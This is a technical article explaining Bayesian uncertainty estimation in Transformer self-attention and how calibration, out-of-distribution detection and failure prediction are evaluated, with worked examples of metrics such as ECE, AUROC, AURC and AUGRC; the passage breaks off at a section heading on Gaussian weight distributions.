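# Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Transformer Self-Attention, and Its Use in Out-of-Distribution Detection and Failure Prediction

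## Self-attention, softmax confidence and Bayesian prediction

Bayesian uncertainty estimation in self-attention is a group of methods for measuring the uncertainty of predictions made by a Transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models and many image classifiers. An ordinary Transformer has one fixed set of learned numbers, its weights, and gives one list of class probabilities for each input. Bayesian versions replace some fixed quantity in the attention layers with a probability distribution. Running the network several times on the same input, with a new draw from that distribution each time, gives several predictions. The spread among them indicates how much the answer depends on things the training data did not determine.

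Researchers want such a measure mainly for two jobs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding from a score whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, for example a picture of a shoe given to a network trained to read digits. Failure prediction means ranking a network's predictions so that the wrong ones receive the lowest confidence. The probability an ordinary classifier gives to its top class can already serve as the score for both jobs without extra computation. A Bayesian method is worth its additional computation only if it does better than this probability.

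### Scaled dot-product attention

A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces in a text or small patches in an image. Each token enters the network as a vector, and successive layers revise these vectors. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the architecture around self-attention, an operation that updates each token's vector using information from the other tokens.

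Write $X$ for the matrix whose rows are the token vectors. An attention layer multiplies $X$ by three learned projection matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token:

$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V.$$

The query of one token and the key of another determine how much the one draws from the other, and the value is what it draws. The layer then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

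where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector.

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, computed as the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. If the components of these vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over $d_k$ components has variance $d_k$, so scores typically grow in magnitude with $d_k$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning. The softmax takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, so each row becomes positive numbers that sum to one.

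Suppose a token has scaled scores of 1, 0 and −1 with the three tokens of a short sequence. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the softmax gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention output for that token is 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third.

A layer normally runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own projection matrices. The original model used eight heads with queries, keys and values of length 64. It joined the eight outputs into one vector of length 512 and multiplied it by another learned matrix, $W_O$. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately before the next layer. After training, the same input always produces the same attention weights and output.

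### Softmax confidence and its errors

To classify, the network needs one more step. A final linear layer maps the last representation to $K$ numbers, one for each class, known as logits, and another softmax turns them into class probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the resulting confidence as

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)},$$

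where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. This is the softmax confidence. It shares a formula with the attention weights but not a meaning. Attention weights divide one token's intake among the tokens of the sequence, and a weight of 0.95 carries no information by itself about whether the final classification is right.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that the exponential in the softmax makes high values of $\hat p$ easy to reach. With three classes and logits of (2, 0, 0), the confidence is 0.79. At (4, 0, 0) it is 0.96, and at (6, 0, 0) it exceeds 0.99. The softmax also divides a total probability of one among the training classes, leaving none for an input that belongs to no training class. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise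 and 86% on real digits that it misclassified. A second network, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, had a mean confidence of 80% on its errors.

Training contributes too. Networks are usually trained by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), which adjusts the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible under the model. Its loss, the negative log-likelihood, is small when the correct class has a probability near one. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence. In one of their 110-layer image networks, the predicted probabilities got worse during a phase of training, as measured by the test loss, even though the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

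*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that piecewise affine networks give arbitrarily high confidence to one class when almost any input is scaled up far enough. These networks split the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the scaling factor $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually stays within one region, where the gaps between the logits grow linearly with $\alpha$ and push the confidence towards 1. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, which images with a fixed range of pixel values do not provide. It does not cover Transformers either, because attention multiplies quantities that themselves depend on the input. It does show that softmax does not by itself make confidence fall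 as inputs move away from the training data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence tends to be lower on errors and out-of-distribution inputs than on correct predictions, so it is still useful for ranking predictions. Overconfidence also varies between models. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* described most models as slightly overconfident on in-distribution data, and more so as the data moved away from the training distribution. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, however, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were less confident on in-distribution images than their accuracy warranted. The size of the problem that a Bayesian method has to solve therefore depends a good deal on which deterministic model (one with a single fixed set of weights) it is compared with.

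### Averaging over a posterior

Maximum likelihood selects one setting of the weights, $\theta$. Many other settings would fit the same training data about as well, and they may disagree on an input about which the data contain little information. Bayesian prediction uses all of them. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the weights before any data, and Bayes' rule converts this into the posterior, the distribution after taking the training data $\mathcal D$ into account:

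$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

The prediction for a new input $x^*$ is the average over all weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability. In practice one draws $S$ settings $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(S)}$, runs the network once with each, and averages the class probabilities:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta^{(s)}).$$

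The posterior is hard to compute because $p(\mathcal D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which is impractical to evaluate for a large network. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this integral by taking a guided random walk through the space of weights, and the points it visits follow the posterior in the long run. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have dismissed this method too early. By their account, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training once each chain has a good starting point, and their examples include an image Transformer with 22 million parameters. Most work on Bayesian attention has nevertheless used variational inference, an approximation that requires less computation.

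Variational inference replaces the posterior by the closest member of a simpler family of distributions $q(\theta)$. A common choice gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that training has to find. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior directly, since the posterior is the unknown. An identity gets round this:

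$$\log p(\mathcal D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the part under the brace lowers the last term, the distance to the posterior, by the same amount. The part under the brace is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because the last term is never negative and so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(\mathcal D)$, the log of the evidence.

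The ELBO consists of a fit term minus a KL term. The fit term is high when weights drawn from $q$ make the training labels probable, and on its own it would shrink $q$ to a single point at the maximum likelihood solution. The KL term is a charge for moving away from the prior. With a standard normal prior it comes to

$$-\log\sigma+\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2+\mu^2-1\right)$$

for each weight. This is zero at $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$, and it grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. A weight becomes nearly fixed only where a better fit to the data pays for it.

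*A Multi-target Bayesian Transformer Framework for Predicting Cardiovascular Disease Biomarkers during Pandemics* (2025) uses this expression in its training loss, multiplied by an adjustable factor $\lambda$. The width of the learned distribution therefore depends on the choice of $\lambda$ as well as on the data. The model handles random draws during training in the usual way, writing each sampled weight as $\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, so that gradient descent can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as ordinary numbers. At test time $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed, and each new draw of $\varepsilon$ gives another prediction. Ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one deterministic prediction.

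### Where a distribution can enter an attention layer

An attention layer uses projection matrices to compute attention weights, then uses those weights to compute its outputs. A distribution can replace fixed values at any of these stages, so the model's full set of weights does not have to be random.

The biomarker model places its Gaussian on the projection matrix that transforms the keys. Each draw changes the attention scores, and therefore the attention weights and the output. This applies the standard Bayesian neural network approach, which treats learned parameters as uncertain, to attention. The prior is difficult to choose because it is hard to see what a distribution over matrices implies for the network's predictions. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, suspect that this is why distributions over Transformer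 weights worked poorly in their experiments.

*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), a model of electricity demand, makes the attention weights random by adding Gaussian noise to the attention scores just before the softmax. It learns the size of the noise during training. Each run therefore weights earlier moments differently. The noise doesn't change the value vectors, so a single head can only output different mixtures of the same vectors. If those vectors are nearly identical, even large changes in the attention weights barely change the output.

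Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, put the distribution on the attention output. They calculate a mean and covariance for each head's output using a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every input. The network draws a sample from this distribution and passes it to the next layer, where the procedure repeats. This method models uncertainty directly over the function that the layer computes, rather than over the matrices that produce it.

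### Two kinds of uncertainty

Wherever the randomness enters, the model produces a set of sampled predictions for each input, which can be turned into a score in more than one way. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a scrawled digit that half of all readers take for a 4 and half for a 9, and more data would not remove it. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) explains that in a Bayesian model, the class probabilities under one setting of the weights describe aleatoric uncertainty, while the variation of those probabilities across posterior samples describes epistemic uncertainty.

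Entropy puts numbers on both. For class probabilities $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ it is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, in units called nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Let $p^{(s)}$ be the class probabilities from sample $s$, and $\bar p$ their average. Predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$, the entropy after averaging, and it measures total uncertainty. Mutual information subtracts the mean entropy of the single samples:

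$$\text{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}H\big(p^{(s)}\big).$$

The subtracted part is the aleatoric uncertainty, which each sample has on its own. The remainder is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how far the samples disagree.

In an example with two classes and two samples, both samples are (0.5, 0.5) for one input. For another input, the samples are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

| | Samples agree | Samples conflict |
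|---|---|---|
| Sampled predictions | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) |
| Averaged prediction | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Softmax confidence after averaging | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the samples | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.368 |

The averaged predictions are identical, so every score that depends only on them is identical too. Only mutual information distinguishes the inputs. In the left column, each version of the network makes an uncertain prediction. In the right column, each version makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions disagree, which is the pattern one hopes to see on an input unlike the training data.

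Averaging captures some of the disagreement between samples. The conflicting samples each have a confidence of 0.9, but their average has a confidence of 0.5. A Bayesian model can therefore improve on a deterministic one even when the score is still the highest class probability. However, the averaged confidence doesn't show why it is low. This matters less for finding mistakes, where both inputs in the table are suspect, than for finding out-of-distribution inputs, where the one on the right is the better candidate.

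The reliability of mutual information depends on the samples used to compute it. A deterministic model amounts to a single sample, so its mutual information is zero on every input, including noise. A variational distribution with very small standard deviations gives values near zero, even if the model is called Bayesian. Varied samples may still agree on a wrong answer, and mutual information is then low because the formula does not compare the input with the training data.

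### Methods for comparison

Studies of Bayesian attention usually report the plain deterministic model and some of five other methods, none of which change the attention formula.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the final softmax, and fits $T$ on held-out data after training. A value above 1 lowers the confidence. In the three-class example above, $T=2$ turns logits of (4, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0) and lowers the confidence from 0.96 to 0.79. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that raising the temperature raises the entropy, and that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged. The method often works very well on familiar data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from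 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Under severe image corruption, temperature scaling can widen this gap, as Hekler and colleagues found for EVA.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time, so each run differs slightly, and the average over runs approximates a Bayesian prediction. The original Transformer already used dropout at a rate of 0.1, so the method often needs no retraining. *UAT-LITE* (2026) points out that Bayesian Transformers, by contrast, require a modified architecture and new training. Monte Carlo dropout can still report low uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, applied it to a digit classifier and found pictures of clothing on which the predictive entropy was very low.

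A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. Sommer and Rügamer call ensembles a strong and robust baseline, although they approximate the true posterior only in special cases. Each member needs a full training run, and Cinquin and colleagues trained thirty Transformers for their ensemble.

The last-layer Laplace approximation treats a trained network's weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian around that peak for the final linear layer only. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it rises steeply. The attention layers stay deterministic, so if they map an unfamiliar input to the same final representation as a familiar one, both inputs get the same uncertainty.

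The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses that weakness with two changes to the network. It limits the spectral norm of the weight matrices in the hidden layers, so that inputs that are far apart tend to stay far apart in the final representation, and it replaces the last linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process whose variance grows with distance from the training data. SNGP estimates uncertainty in a single forward pass.

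## How uncertainty estimates are tested: calibration, out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction

Papers on Bayesian attention compare models on calibration as well as on OOD detection and failure prediction. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration depends on the confidence values themselves, while the other two tasks depend only on their order and so can also use entropy or mutual information as the score.

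### Shifted inputs, foreign inputs and failures

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. The classifier can fail on an ordinary photograph of an ape, even when the data haven't changed. A blurred photograph of an ape, or a photograph of a breed missing from the training set, involves a distribution shift, but "ape" is still the right answer and the classifier may well give it. A picture of a house number belongs to a new class, so neither available answer is right.

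| Input and prediction | Distribution shift | New class | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ape, "ape" | no | no | no |
| Ordinary ape, "bear" | no | no | yes |
| Blurred ape, "ape" | yes | no | no |
| Blurred ape, "bear" | yes | no | yes |
| House number, either answer | no | yes | yes |

A detector of new classes should flag only the house number. A failure predictor should also flag the two apes misclassified as bears, but not the blurred ape, which was classified correctly. Authors often use "OOD" for both shifted inputs and new classes, so readers can't tell from a test set's name which task it belongs to.

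### Scoring the probabilities

The negative log-likelihood (NLL), which networks minimise in training, also serves as a test score:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class of test input $i$. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. A method can lower its NLL through better accuracy, better calibration or a better order. Jaeger and colleagues object to it as a test of failure prediction for this reason.

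Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. It sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there, as *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions fall into a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and the other 40 into a bin with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.75. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Overconfidence and underconfidence cancel only within a bin, so the ECE depends on the bin boundaries. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin.

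The definition of ECE also varies. Chen and Li calculated it over all classes in the conference version of their paper and over only the top class in a later version. On a dataset with a hundred classes, most class probabilities are close to zero and nearly correct, so including them can make the average gap look much smaller. ECE values from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

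### Scoring the order

AUROC compares every positive case with every negative case:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\sum_{j\in -}\Big(\mathbb 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

In failure prediction, correct answers are the positives, wrong answers are the negatives, and $s$ is the confidence. In OOD detection, in-distribution inputs are the positives and OOD inputs are the negatives. Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set.

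The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) uses a single threshold $\tau$, set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. It is the share of foreign inputs that the detector then accepts as well:

$$\text{FPR@95}=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})\ge\tau\big),\qquad\text{with } P\big(s(x_{\text{in}})\ge\tau\big)=0.95.$$

A lower FPR@95 is better, and a random score gives 0.95. A score can do well on AUROC but very badly on FPR@95. Suppose 90 of 100 familiar images score above every foreign image, while the other ten are so ambiguous that they score below every foreign image. The AUROC is 0.9. But accepting 95 familiar images requires a threshold low enough to include five of the ambiguous ones, which also admits every foreign image, so FPR@95 is 1.

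### The usual data

Most image experiments start from CIFAR-100 or its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10, each with 50,000 training images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C each contain 750,000 corrupted images, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities to the original 10,000 test images. The labels stay the same, so researchers can measure accuracy and calibration as the corruption gets worse. A good model's confidence should fall by about as much as its accuracy.

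Tests of OOD detection usually use SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, as the out-of-distribution data. SVHN shares no classes with CIFAR and looks very different. Distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is harder because both contain small photographs of animals and vehicles. Chen and Li use six tasks, pairing each CIFAR dataset with the other, SVHN and mini-ImageNet. They use predictive entropy as the OOD score.

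Some out-of-distribution test sets contain in-distribution images, so a detector can be marked wrong for correctly labeling an image in-distribution. Reviewing earlier work in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) notes that more than half the images in some popular test sets for ImageNet classifiers show objects from the training classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image in a set that is supposedly far from ImageNet.

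Rankings of detectors also change from one dataset to the next. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, the detector with the best average across seventeen image domains failed on ImageNet, and the one with the best worst-case result did badly on CIFAR-100. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, obtained different results from slightly different versions of the same network architecture. A small lead on one pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

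For text, the usual dataset is CoLA, in which a model has to judge whether an English sentence is linguistically acceptable. Its OOD set takes sentences from publications that did not supply any training sentences. The two possible answers stay the same, so this is a distribution shift, and Chen and Li use it to test accuracy and calibration. Accuracy on CoLA usually means the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the four counts of true and false positives and negatives:

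$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guesses. If 70% of the sentences in a test set are acceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" has an accuracy of 70%, but its MCC is 0 by convention. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) also uses CoLA for failure prediction, and reports little earlier work on that task for text.

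### How the tasks come apart

Chen and Li point out that a model can reach zero ECE by ignoring its input and always predicting the class frequencies. With ten equally common classes, its confidence is always 0.1 and it is right a tenth of the time. Because every prediction has the same confidence, its AUROC for failure prediction is 0.5. A model can also have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but if all its predictions fall into one bin, its ECE is 0.39.

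Calibration matters when a person reads the probability or weighs it against how harmful a mistake would be. Jaeger and colleagues argue that to filter out doubtful predictions, it is enough to rank them by confidence, since one can then choose a threshold on validation data that rejects 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors among the rest. They tested such thresholds on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where the error guarantees began to fail.

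Temperature scaling shows how a method can repair calibration without touching the order, at least with two classes. The confidence is then

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-|z_1-z_2|/T)},$$

which always grows with the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by the same $T$ cannot change which prediction has the larger one, so AUROC stays exactly as it was.

With three classes this no longer holds. Suppose one input has logits (6, 5, 0) and another has logits (2, 0, 0). Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79 at $T=1$, but 0.60 and 0.58 at $T=2$, so the order reverses. The first input has one close competing class, while the second has two more distant ones. A higher temperature narrows the differences between classes, and the number of competing classes then matters more than how close the nearest one is. The predicted classes do not change, so any change in AUROC comes from the order alone.

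OOD detection and failure prediction can require opposite confidence scores for the same input. In the example of the hundred familiar images, suppose the model misclassifies exactly the ten ambiguous ones. Giving them very low confidence is ideal for failure prediction, but it also made FPR@95 equal 1. A perfect OOD detector would accept all hundred familiar images, including the ten misclassified ones. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) says that existing detectors confuse misclassified familiar inputs with foreign ones, and describes this as an overlooked limitation.

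Jaeger and colleagues propose excluding misclassified familiar inputs when testing on new classes, so that a method is not penalized for assigning them high uncertainty. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) similarly takes classification errors into account when testing on shifted images. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified familiar images, then reports separately how many shifted images are accepted among those classified correctly, where acceptance is a success, and among those misclassified, where it is an error.

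### Risk, coverage and accuracy

AUROC has a further weakness when a method changes the classifier, as Bayesian attention does. Different models make different mistakes, so, as Jaeger and colleagues put it, each method creates its own test set. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right and has an AUROC of 0.7. A worse version makes ten additional errors, all with lower confidence than any right answer. If the confidence ranking is otherwise unchanged, its AUROC is about 0.85, although it gets only 80 images right.

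Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which takes both the number of errors and their order into account. One sorts the predictions from most to least confident and accepts only the first $k$. The coverage is $k/N$, the share of predictions accepted, and the selective risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages this risk over all values of $k$:

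$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th most confident prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower is better. Five predictions are enough to see it at work:

| Predictions accepted | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 1/4 |
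| 5 | wrong | 1.0 | 2/5 |

The five risks add up to 0.983, so their mean, the AURC, is about 0.197. The AUROC of the same list is 5/6, because three right and two wrong answers make six pairs and only one pair is in the wrong order, with the wrong answer third and the right one fourth. Some programs join the points of the risk curve with straight lines and would give an AURC of 0.157. With thousands of test inputs, the two methods give almost the same value.

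AURC depends heavily on accuracy. If the order is random, the expected risk at every coverage equals the overall error rate $r$, and so does the expected AURC. If the order is perfect, the risk stays at zero until all the right answers are in, then climbs to $r$. For a large test set, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) derives the resulting area:

$$\text{AURC}^*\approx r+(1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

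A model with 60% accuracy ($r=0.4$) has an AURC of 0.094 if its confidence ranks every correct prediction above every error. A model with 95% accuracy that ranks its predictions at random has an AURC of about 0.05. Lower AURC is better, so the second model gets the better score even though its confidence carries no information about its errors.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a system to use may well prefer the 95% model, which makes far fewer errors. A paper that presents a new uncertainty estimate has to show something else, since a small gain in accuracy can lower AURC without any improvement in the estimate. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* subtracts the best AURC possible at the model's accuracy, which gives the excess AURC. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) also divides by the excess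 AURC of a random order:

$$\text{NAURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{r-\text{AURC}^*}.$$

This normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one at any accuracy.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, random order | 95% | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 1 |
| Inaccurate model, perfect order | 60% | 1 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 |

For the five predictions above, the best possible order gives an AURC of 0.13, so the normalised value is (0.197 − 0.13) / (0.4 − 0.13), or about 0.25.

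### Traub and colleagues' generalised risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to AURC for a different reason. Jaeger is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from the group that had recommended the measure. Selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted predictions, which is small at low coverage, so errors among the most confident predictions have a large effect on the AURC. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in the most confident prediction adds about 14 times as much to the AURC as an error in one ranked in the middle.

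Their alternative divides by the size of the whole test set at every threshold. This generalised risk is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. The area under its curve, AUGRC, weights each error in proportion to its position, so an error in first place counts about twice as much as one in the middle. It also has an exact relation to accuracy $a$ and to the AUROC for failure prediction:

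$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) always falls when either accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed, but the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) does not always fall. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with the score of a network trained to abstain. The abstaining network had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC because a few of the abstaining network's 446 errors were highly confident. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

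AUGRC still rewards accuracy, by design. In the comparison above, the accurate model with the random order scores 0.025 and the inaccurate model with the perfect order scores 0.08, so the accurate model again does better. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, where users want to know how often an accepted answer is wrong, but they object to averaging it over all thresholds.

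Their results also indicate roughly how much temperature scaling changes the order in practice. On CAMELYON, a two-class set of medical images, AUGRC was 0.00813 with or without it. On CIFAR-100, AUGRC rose from 0.0546 to 0.0548.

### The objection that classifiers answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a more basic criticism of OOD detection. It argues that a classifier's uncertainty shows whether it is unsure which training class to choose, while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained on cats and dogs does not have to learn what distinguishes animals from airplanes, so it may confidently classify an airplane as a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

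They found mistakes in both directions. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network has good reason to be unsure about the label even though the photograph is familiar. Using uncertainty to separate these photographs from foreign ones gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about foreign images. Across 14 image models, including Transformers, scores computed from the logits had an average FPR@95 of over 60%.

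They also tested BART, a text Transformer, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a second dataset, SNLI, its FPR@95 was above 0.95, no better than a random score. But SNLI is a distribution shift that keeps the same task and the same three answers, so low uncertainty there is a fault only where BART's answers are wrong.

The part of the argument about epistemic uncertainty is the most relevant to Bayesian attention. As training data accumulate, the posterior over a network's weights narrows. In the limit of infinite data, all networks sampled from the posterior make the same predictions, so mutual information is zero on every input, including OOD inputs. Mutual information therefore cannot measure whether an input is OOD. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training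 data, its OOD detection got worse and approached that of the deterministic model.

This limit applies to a fixed set of weights that enough data can determine. A Gaussian process can avoid it if its kernel makes function values at distant inputs nearly independent, because data from one region then provide little information about another and the variance there stays high. But in a deep network, the kernel is applied to learned representations of the input. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The representations of dogs and cats largely overlapped, and a detector based on distance in that space had an AUROC of 0.537. A Gaussian process on the same representations would have the same problem.

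Balachandran replies that some failures come from faulty benchmarks and disappear when the benchmarks are corrected. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, because the training data had included memos, the class that was supposed to be out-of-distribution. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. The corrected experiments also partly support Li and colleagues. A classifier trained with labelled out-of-distribution examples separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched this performance.

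Larger models may also help, and Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data generally does. So far this has not been enough for difficult cases. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds its out-of-distribution set from images in the ImageNet validation set. The best combination of model and detector, which used the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3, still had an FPR@95 of 64.4%, compared with 80.2% for the much older ResNet-50.

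Researchers can also train the model on out-of-distribution examples. Li and colleagues found that this works when later out-of-distribution inputs resemble those examples. However, a CIFAR-10 network trained to be uncertain on out-of-distribution images lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on shifted images. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) finds a related problem in detectors tuned on samples from the same out-of-distribution dataset used to test them. Most of the reported gain vanished when the whole dataset was held out of the tuning.

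The objection is much weaker for failure prediction, where a score should capture doubt about the label. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may have only one official label. A classifier that divides its probability between the two objects has a real chance of being marked wrong, so its low confidence is correct even if the photograph closely resembles the training data.

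## Distributions over the projection matrices of attention

The most direct way to make attention Bayesian is to put a distribution on the query, key and value matrices, which an attention layer learns. Researchers first did this for whole Transformers trained from scratch, and the predictions usually got worse. Later work starts from a pretrained language model and puts the distribution on a small learned change to its matrices.

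### One Gaussian per weight

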